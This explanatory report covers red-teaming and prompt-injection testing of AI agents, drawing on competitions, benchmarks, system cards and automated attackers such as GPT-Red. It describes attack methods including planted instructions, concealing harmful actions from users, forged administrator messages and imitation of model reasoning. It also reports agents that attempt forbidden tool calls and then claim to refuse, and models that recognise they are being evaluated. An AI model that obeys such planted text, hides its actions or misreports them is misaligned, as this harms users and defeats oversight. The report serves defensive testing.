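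Finally, the user may have bad intentions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tools and 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and ran each request ten times. The model refused 90.3% of the time, and it completed 98.4% of a matching set of legitimate or borderline security requests. In a separate test with 112 harmful tasks on a simulated computer, it refused about 86%, compared with 94% for Opus 5.

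### The parts of an agent test

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a widely used environment for testing agents against indirect prompt injection. It simulates office work such as banking, workplace chat and travel planning. CAISI used it for its hijacking experiments. Each AgentDojo test has four parts, shown here with Zhu and Yang's banking example and an equivalent for the email assistant.

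| Part | Banking agent | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate user task | Pay the bill in this file | Summarise this morning's mail |
| Hostile item in the data | Text planted in the bill | Text planted in a supplier's email |
| Hostile goal | Transfer as much money as possible to the attacker | Send a contract to an outside address |
| Check of the final state | Has money reached the attacker's account? | Has the contract gone to that address? |

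A program can do the final check because it can inspect the whole simulated bank or mailbox. The result doesn't depend on which steps the agent took or how it described them. Another check tests whether the agent completed the user's task.

The second check exposes agents that are merely weak, as well as those that refuse everything. Zhu and Yang warn that a weak agent may appear safe because it can't carry out the attacker's plan. An agent that often fails to complete a five-step payment will also fail at many five-step thefts. If the company switches to a more capable model, the attack success rate may therefore rise even if the new model is no easier to fool.

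Zhu and Yang also measured partial progress. For each hostile goal, they listed the tool calls an attacker would need the agent to make and recorded how far through the list it got. They used these measurements to train an automated attacker, which could learn from near misses. In AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks, the attacker succeeded in 77.1% of cases, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automated method they tried.

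### The 2025 competition

In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition, with sponsors including UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports the results for agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. In one scenario, a medical assistant had to keep other patients' records private. In another, a shopping assistant had information showing that its user was 14 and had to refuse to buy a gun.

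Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could try to persuade the agent directly or plant instructions in data it would read, and they saw the results immediately. An automated judge scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American government institutes decided appeals that needed closer review.

The participants succeeded in about 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts, or about 3%. Yet they repeatedly got every model to show every target behaviour. This was possible despite the low success rate because they made so many attempts. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were up to 968 combinations to attack. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each combination would have received about 1,860 attempts and failed about 64 times. Even a combination ten times harder to attack than average would have had a 99.8% chance of failing at least once.

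Real attempts were not evenly spread or independent, because participants learned from their own and each other's successes. But the calculation shows why a 3% success rate isn't very reassuring if an attacker can keep trying.

Zou and colleagues mainly report a third measure, successes divided by user sessions, which came to 12.7%. The competition's attack success rate was therefore 3%, 13% or 100%, depending on whether one counts attempts, sessions or target behaviours.

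Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, where the success rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The scenarios weren't identical for the two types of attack, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. Still, a company that tested its assistant only by typing hostile requests would probably have underestimated the danger.

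Afterwards, the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per target behaviour, the models failed on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours. The models that did so included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. An attacker with a good collection of old attacks may therefore need only a few attempts, even against an unfamiliar model.

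### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's next large competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, also tested whether attackers could hide an attack from the user. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final answer from revealing this. Users can often open a log of the agent's actions, but few will read a long one, so a hidden attack may go unnoticed until after it has caused harm.

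The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them, agents used tools for tasks such as shopping, healthcare and home automation. In another 15 they wrote software, and in the remaining eight they operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Participants controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a code comment. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger.

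A program checked whether the agent had taken that action. A language model then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on several criteria, including concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the program, so concealment didn't count in those.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so the attackers didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

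The overall rate of about 3% is close to the 2025 figure, but this doesn't mean that agents had failed to improve. The second competition used newer models and different scenarios, allowed only indirect attacks and usually required concealment.

The concealment condition also makes the headline rates understate how often agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also passed the check on its final answer. About a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful actions did. A user who can see an attack may be able to limit the damage, but can't take back a contract the assistant has already sent. Testers should report harmful actions and concealed harmful actions separately.

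**Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to weaker ones.** Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, although they worked on other vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2025.

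Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something basic about how models follow instructions to succeed against a robust model, while simpler tricks also work on weaker models. Whatever the reason, a company can't conclude much if a strong model resists attacks collected from a weak one. Attacks that beat the strongest available model are much more useful to store for later tests.

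The competition also shows how much test results can depend on a few skilled people. One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several agents might have looked safer. Of the 27 strategies the organisers identified, imitating the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, in 4.3% of attempts. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge where a text comes from partly by its style.

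### Agents connected to workplace services

Office agents often connect to several services at once, so an attacker can plant text in one and cause harm through another. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, June 2026) tested this with simulated versions of 24 services, including Gmail, Slack and the customer database Salesforce. For each scenario, an attacking model wrote a new injection and had up to five attempts, which let it revise the injection after feedback from the judge.

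Most of the attacks exploited vague requests. In one example, a user asks the agent to update a customer's account note and email a summary to the account owner. An attacker has edited the note to say that summaries now go to a different address. The edit looks like routine business information, not an instruction to disobey the user, and the agent has to work out whether to trust it.

Attacks fully or partly succeeded in 32% of 215 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models in between. These are success rates per scenario, with several tries allowed at each, so they can't be compared directly with the 3% success rate per attempt in the competitions.

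Clear limits in the user's request made attacks much less successful. When the user said something like "update only the description", attacks that tried to change other details or use additional tools worked at most 2% of the time on any model. Setting such limits takes little effort when the task allows it, but an employee who asks for a summary of the morning's mail can't specify in advance everything the assistant should ignore.

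Dingeto and Leeney also ran 50 scenarios in which the agent read the hostile text in one service and acted in another. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 68% of them. The email assistant's team should therefore test services in combination as well as alone, for example with a calendar invitation that changes where an email goes.

The rates are higher than a random set of office tasks would give, because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku 4.5 had at least partly worked. They treat the absolute rates as upper bounds and put more weight on the ranking of models. But selecting scenarios by Haiku's failures can also distort the ranking, especially Haiku's position. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and models from other companies is less affected.

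They also built a filter that inspects what a service returns before the agent reads it. In scenarios where attacks had previously worked, the filter cut their success rate from 86–88% to about 11% for three models. The test reused the injections that had worked without the filter, so the attacker had no chance to adapt. Given Nasr and colleagues' results with other detectors, a company would want an adaptive test before relying on the 11% figure.

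### Recent figures from developers

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 includes results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions, with 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 1.0% within 15 attempts. For most models from other companies, between 24% and 53% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. The best of those models, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%. The Claude models ran with their general blocking classifiers but without their special protections against prompt injection. The other models may have had extra safeguards.

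Changes to the benchmark can look like changes in a model. In July The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after the benchmark gained new scenarios and attacks and the testing conditions changed.

The benchmark is also a fixed attack set. For a harder test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. The table shows Fable 5.1's results, along with results from a browser test that reused attacks developed against an older Claude model. The safeguards in the last column are detectors for injected instructions. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

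| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attacks without these safeguards | Successful attacks with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.3% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.1%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.9%; 38 of 40 | 12.8%; 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.6%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

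In the stronger coding test, the safeguards stopped most individual attempts but protected only two more scenarios. They would help considerably against an attacker who gets one try, but much less against one who can try 200 times unnoticed. Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than a real attack, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios and repeated attempts in a real attack risk detection.

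In the stronger coding test, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier passed about 64% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through that model. The classifier was meant to reduce cybersecurity risks, but it made the agent more vulnerable to these attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

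A model's weak points can also change from one version to the next. In February, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a coding test, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance, at least one of the 200 would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario. Some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, so testers should report results by scenario as well as an average.

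In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker worked on the Sol version, while 3.77% of indirect attacks did. The indirect rates were 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks and environments, so these numbers don't show whose agents are safer. Both companies have since released newer models.

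### What simulated settings leave out

A simulation usually gives the attacker more information than a real outsider would have. In the 2026 competition, participants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for. Someone emailing the company's assistant would have to guess what the employee would ask and which tools the assistant had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and caution that the rates don't measure how often real attacks happen.

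Other omissions make agents look safer. The 2026 competition didn't cover attacks that unfold over several exchanges, so it couldn't show whether an instruction saved in memory would cause harm a week later. Contestants also had only a few weeks to attack the agents, with many scenarios to choose from.

The organisers of that competition asked providers to turn off extra filters so they could test the models themselves. A real product may have such filters, along with a mail server that blocks certain addresses or a manager who approves payments. It may also have flaws that the simulation lacked, such as an account with access to far more files than it needs.

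How realistic a simulation is may affect how often attacks succeed. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against coding agents and 4.8% of the time against agents using other tools. The coding scenarios drew on real transcripts, while a language model simulated some of the other tools' responses. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the realistic transcripts were closer to what models had seen in safety training. If so, artificial scenarios could exaggerate the danger, but the coding tasks may also have been harder to attack.

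A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In a September 2026 update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and pointed to evidence that the model was aware of being evaluated. Testers of the email assistant can reduce this problem by building scenarios from the company's own mail, with names and confidential details replaced.

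## Why a result at one layer does not settle another

A product can leak data through parts that no test of its model covers, as EchoLeak showed. A product's permissions can also make a weakness in its model harmless. Several research groups have tested the same models in more than one setting to measure how far results carry over.

### From chat to action

The best-known comparison, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025), dates from 2024. The researchers wrote 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser and paired each with a chat request. For example, a model might be asked in chat to write a deceptive email, and the agent to write it to a particular address. For 77 of the tasks, the researchers used imitation websites to avoid harming anyone. The judge, usually GPT-4o, counted an agent's attempt at the harm even if it failed.

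GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, without any jailbreak. Rewording the requests that the agent had refused raised the total to 98%. The gap varied a lot between models. Agents using Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10% of the original requests.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether tools or long inputs alone could explain the difference. Giving the chat models dummy tools had little effect, and so did putting a long web page before the request, except with Gemini 1.5. They suspected that the models' safety training had included too few agent tasks.

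Newer models still have this problem, to very different degrees. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools for regulated work, such as retrieving patient records, and looked for runs in which the model attempted a forbidden action and then refused in its final message. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, this happened in 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals and 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. A tester who read only the final messages would have marked all these runs as safe.

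Sonnet 4.5's advantage came mostly from using tools less. With neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs where they used tools, each of the six models avoided forbidden actions only 11% to 24% of the time.

In October 2026, Gupta, Saha and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open-weight models matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to unsafe tool calls when the model had tools. This range is a poor estimate for the best current models, because the models tested were small or fairly old and the tool versions of the requests named the tools to use, which may have encouraged the models to act.

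Gupta and colleagues also found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented only some of the unsafe tool calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

Training on chat refusals can still make tool use safer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small trial where this training made some models less likely to call tools for harmful requests, without affecting the legitimate behaviour tested. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, also made fewer legitimate calls.

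Whether a result carries over from one layer to another may depend on the type of harm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents in 14 fields and found that they resisted producing sexual content or helping with weapons better than they resisted leaking sensitive data. Sexual content is recognisable from the request, but sending a contract may be harmful only because of who receives it. A chat test therefore probably predicts better whether the email assistant will write something vile than whether it will send a file to the wrong person.

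An agent can also improve when chat results barely change. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 handled harmful requests about as well as Sonnet 4.6 overall, but refused malicious requests in the coding tool Claude Code much more reliably. It also refused legitimate requests there more often.

### From one agent to another

Attacks can succeed at very different rates on two agents built on the same model. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried handwritten prompt injections on browser agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none of the 140 attempts succeeded. In a coding agent, the most effective handwritten attack succeeded in all 40 attempts on Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4.

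Saban thinks developers have concentrated their safety training on browsers. But the coding attacks may simply have been harder to resist. They used different text, hidden in *skill files*, which tell an agent how to do a task. An agent is supposed to follow a skill file but treat a web page only as information.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested the same attack text in two places: the data a tool returned and the description of the tool given to the model. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the data and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Among the 13 models tested, 35 of the 78 possible pairs changed order between the two placements, so a company choosing the safer of two models could have picked a different one depending on where the testers put the attack.

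The software that runs the model and gives it tools also affects whether an attack is detected. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a Claude Opus model detected an attack hidden in a code repository in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. Claude Code has a checkpoint before it runs anything, while Copilot CLI runs the code and then reports. Copilot CLI did better than Claude Code on a different attack.

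*Trojan Horse* (2026) concludes that the choice of model matters more than the choice of agent software. In its tests, changing only the model moved the attack success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points. *SkillHarm* (2026) found that both mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 was much easier to attack in the agent software OpenCode than in Claude Code, but was still safer than GPT-5.4 when both ran in OpenCode. A company that changes either the model or the agent software should therefore test the new combination.

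### When permissions make a weakness harmless

An application can also be safe when its model is not. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested browser agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 and were signed in to a user's account. A note on a web page led them to approve another program's access to the account, or to register an outside address to receive the account's billing events. The users had asked for neither. Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs.

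Seven of 10 attacks still succeeded after Hossen told Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Hossen then moved the check to the service that received the request. Before the agent started, the service got a list of the exact approvals and addresses that the task allowed, and it rejected everything else. The agents still followed the planted note in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every request. It accepted the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

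A test of the model would have recorded 70 failures, and a test of the finished action would have recorded none. The company needs both results because the same weakness could become dangerous again if the company later connects the agent to a service without this check. The protection also depends on an accurate list, which is easy to write when an employee names one account and harder when the request is to "sort out the setup".

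Cartagena and Teixeira saw a similar pattern when they blocked forbidden tool calls. With neutral instructions, the share of runs that exposed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before.

### Teams of agents

When a product divides a job between several agents, testing each agent separately may not be enough. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the conduct of single agents with that of teams using the same model. The study covered only Claude models and did not test how well the agents resist attack.

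In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had a manager, who divided the work, and eight coders, who couldn't message each other.

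With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A model's gap on one task was a poor guide to its gap on the other.

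Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

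Having the agents review each other's work or join a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it.

Each coder's part could work as specified while the finished program missed patients. If the email assistant used separate agents to read, draft and send messages, the company would need to test them together on complete tasks and check the outcome. It would also need to attack the agents as a group, since this study doesn't show whether an outsider could exploit the gaps between them.

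### What each test would show for the email assistant

The table lists seven possible failures and shows whether a test at each layer would reveal them. The application here can only summarise mail, while the agent can also send it.

| Failure | Model alone | Application | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a fraud letter on request | Yes: the letter is in the reply | Partly: a filter may block the letter and hide the model's weakness | Partly: the test shows whether the letter gets sent, but safeguards may hide the weakness |
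| Refuses a harmful request but carries it out anyway | No: the model has no tools | No: the application can't send anything | Yes: the message is in the outbox |
| Shows an employee a colleague's file | No: there are no files or accounts | Yes: testers can search as each user | By chance: the task may never lead to that file |
| Leaks data when the page loads an image | No: there is no page | Yes: the data reaches a server the testers control | Only if the test includes the real page |
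| Obeys a planted email and sends out a contract | Partly: the text may mislead the model, but there is no contract to send | Partly: the test shows whether the email reaches the model, but not whether the assistant would send the contract | Yes: the contract is in the outbox |
| Uses an outdated attachment reader that lets an intruder in | No: the test doesn't use the reader | Yes: testers can check its version and what it can reach | Unlikely: normal attachments still open correctly |
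| Has several agents that each leave the recipient check to another | No: there is only one model | No: nothing gets sent | Only if the agents work together in the test |

Companies that use the same model can share the results of the fraud-letter test, so the developer or an outside body can run it once for all of them. But the results apply only to the version tested. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, even though the newer model faced only half as many families of attack.

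Each company also needs to repeat some of these tests with its own standing instructions, because those instructions can change the results. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden tool calls in 16% of runs when the instructions encouraged tool use and in 73% when they stressed safety.

Companies can also share information about flaws in common software. If one company finds a dangerous flaw in an attachment reader, every company using that version should replace it. But each company has to check for itself what an intruder could reach through the reader. It also has to check its own file permissions, the page that displays answers, and the agent's ability to send mail, because these depend on how it has set up its product.

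For these parts, companies can share test methods, such as planting an invented contract number, even though they can't share results. Earlier results can also help testers decide where to start. Sakib and colleagues used results from three kinds of simulated work to predict whether a model would be more vulnerable to attacks through tool data or through tool descriptions in a fourth kind. They were right 77% of the time, which is accurate enough to decide which to test first, but both still need testing.

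## Finding new attacks: staff, automated attackers and outsiders

Testers can begin with published attacks, but these become less useful as developers train models to resist them, and none were designed for the company's email assistant. New attacks come from six main sources.

| Source | What it is good at finding | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | Attacks that combine several parts of the product, and harms that take judgement to recognise | Skilled people's time | Weaknesses that follow from assumptions they share with the developers |
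| Automated attackers | Many working attacks for a goal that someone has set | Computing power, especially for training | Goals and routes that nobody gave them |
| Competitions | Varied attacks from hundreds of people | Prizes and a safe set of test scenarios | Faults in one company's own set-up |
| Paid reward programmes | Flaws in the live product and the software around it | Payments, and staff to check reports | Anything the terms exclude |
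| Independent researchers | Flaws in software that many companies share | Staff to respond, with little control over timing | Products that don't interest them |
| Attacks seen in real use | What attackers actually do | Harm to the victims | Attacks that nobody has noticed or tried |

### Microsoft's case for people

Microsoft's red team used to test by hand, but now relies heavily on PyRIT, its open-source tool for automating attacks. PyRIT can rewrite a prompt in many forms, run known attack strategies and score the replies. It can also repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. But Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved.

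One reason is expertise. A language model can judge fairly well whether a reply contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or chemical weapons, and Microsoft's team has had to ask specialists about such replies. Another is culture, because what counts as harmful varies between countries. The team's evidence on this is mixed. Its Phi-3.5 models received their later training only in English, yet their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. This is weak evidence about languages with less training text, or about harms that an English-speaking tester wouldn't recognise.

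Some tests also call for emotional judgement. Microsoft's testers have played users who had lost a loved one or were thinking of harming themselves, and had to judge how someone in that state would take the chatbot's replies. The work can be upsetting, so Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to have mental health support and be able to step away.

People can also plan an attack across a whole product. In one operation, the team used prompt injections written by hand to discover an application's internal functions, then to make the application write a program that called them. Running the program exposed private user data.

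Microsoft's argument rests on work done up to October 2024. Automated attackers have become much stronger since then.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

In December 2025, OpenAI described the automated attacker behind the resignation letter. OpenAI had built the attacker to test the agent in its Atlas browser and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. This method suits attacks on agents because an attack may need dozens of steps, and the attacker may learn only at the end whether it worked.

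The attacker can test an injection in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator works out how the Atlas agent would respond to the text and returns the agent's actions and written reasoning. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again, often several times. The reasoning is more useful than a plain "failed" because it may show that the agent noticed the instruction and why it ignored it.

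OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to users, so outsiders have less to learn from. OpenAI hopes this advantage, its computing power and its knowledge of its own defences will let it find attacks before anyone else does.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, giving priority to attacks that still succeed. Staff also use the record of the attack to improve monitoring, the agent's instructions and other safeguards. If they see criminals using a new technique, they can put it through the same process. OpenAI had already sent Atlas users one update produced this way, with a retrained model and stronger safeguards.

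OpenAI said the attacker used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. Most earlier automated attackers got an agent to produce a particular phrase or make one unwanted tool call, but this one could steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. The resignation letter is an example, since the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

However, a single example can't show how the automated attacker compares with people. OpenAI's post gives no success rates from before or after the update, and no count of the new strategies. It also doesn't compare how much effort the attacker and the human testers put in, so a longer human campaign might have found the same strategies. OpenAI didn't measure how far ahead of outside attackers it was, although the purpose of the loop is to stay ahead of them.

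After OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October, several outside security researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the browser's agent (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI says it began hardening Atlas long before the launch.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI supplied some of the missing figures in July 2026, when it described a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-5.5 and trained it by *self-play*, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time.

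In each round, the attacker receives a goal, such as making an agent post a password to an outside server, and one place where it may write, such as the body of an email. It also receives the user's latest message and can test versions of its attack on the target before submitting one. The attacker gets no reward if its attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, the attacker gets a reward if the target does the harmful thing, and the target gets one if it resists and finishes the user's task. Requiring the target to finish the task keeps it from learning to refuse everything.

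In Wallace and colleagues' early trials with a single target, their attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack, much as DeepMind's had in 2022. When they set it against nine different models, it learned to look for each model's weaknesses, and attacks that beat one model did not always work on the others.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from the late-2025 competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. The human figure is probably an average over individual attacks rather than the share of scenarios that anyone broke, since contestants broke even the most resistant model in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). If so, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with a typical human attack, not with the best that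 hundreds of people achieved together.

Much of the advantage also came from practice. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that couldn't try its attacks first did about as well as the human testers. It did much better with access to the target, and GPT-Red did better still. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker that could learn from each attempt succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

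GPT-Red also attacked a real product, a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent built by Andon Labs sets the machine's prices, orders stock and talks to customers on Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation to practise on. It then got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The price attack used forged details that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Success against the live agent is better evidence than success in a simulation, although an outside attacker would rarely have such a close simulation to practise on.

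Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) cites this as a drawback of the method, and few companies could afford that much computing power. They can't use GPT-Red itself either, because OpenAI keeps it internal so that criminals can't use it. A cheaper attacker uses an existing model, without further training, to revise an injection after each failure. The one in *Agent Against Agent* also saves strategies that worked and can reuse them on later tasks and other targets. This kind of attacker would be a more realistic choice for the email assistant.

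### How well Microsoft's argument holds up

Once someone has chosen a goal and a place to attack, the case for having people write each attack looks much weaker than in 2024. OpenAI points out that human exercises are slow and can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. Microsoft also has evidence for automation. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the CART program, found more failures by adapting tests automatically than by replaying stored ones.

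But people still made many of the important choices in these studies. OpenAI's researchers decided what GPT-Red should try to achieve, where it could write and what counted as success. For jailbreaks, they scored answers against a description of the most harmful possible reply, so someone first had to know what that reply would be. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of kinds of attack or whole scenarios that it misses.

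A trained attacker can also do badly when the goal changes. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Training raised its success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had practised, but only from 21% to 29% on new ones. Its successful attacks were also slightly less varied than the untrained model's. GPT-Red did well on unfamiliar scenarios, perhaps because OpenAI used a much larger model and a wider range of training tasks, but the two studies used different tests.

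Nobody yet knows how much of the range of possible attacks an automated attacker covers. *AutoPI* (2026) reviews recent attackers for prompt injection and finds no fixed, shared list of techniques to compare them against. Google, for example, rewards its automated Gemini 4 testing system for finding new techniques, but has not published a list of them or any coverage figures. If the company's automated attacker stops finding ways to fool the email assistant, the assistant may have become more robust, or the attacker may have stopped producing new techniques.

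Nolan also quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, who raises a more basic doubt. He says red teaming and AI-based searches can catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic", because the limits on what agents may do remain unclear. GPT-Red's attacks go well beyond obvious failures, but his objection still applies to an agent with broad permissions.

For the email assistant, it would make sense for people to decide which harms matter, look for attack routes that cross several parts of the product and check doubtful verdicts, while an automated attacker tries the many possible wordings. The company should still have people write some attacks, because when Nasr and colleagues tested published defences, human contestants found successful attacks that automated search missed.

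### What outsiders contribute

A company that discovers an attack internally may have only a short lead over outsiders. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate the target's reasoning. OpenAI believed these were new at the time, but Ye and colleagues found them too, and they were the most successful strategy in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. Companies should therefore assume that someone else may already have the attacks they find.

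Competitions bring in people who think in many different ways. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends them, and CAISI plans to use the contestants' attacks to improve its own measurements. Competitions can also be cheap, since prizes in the one held in March and April 2025 came to less than $3 per successful attack, not counting the cost of running it. However, contestants attack simulations rather than the company's own assistant.

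Outside testers from government may receive special access. OpenAI built custom configurations for UK AISI to test its safeguards, and UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. UK AISI used manual and automated attacks, and some of the universal jailbreaks it found worked against OpenAI's monitoring systems. In response to the reports, OpenAI fixed product flaws, changed how it enforced its policies and trained its classifiers further. Most companies have no such partner, but those that build on OpenAI's models benefit indirectly.

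Independent researchers choose their own targets, and some examine software that no single company is clearly responsible for. In November 2026, the security firm Alt Security described flaws in products built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other software. The firm got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services and found ways that flawed AI tools could expose private networks. It did not report a breach of Anthropic's systems.

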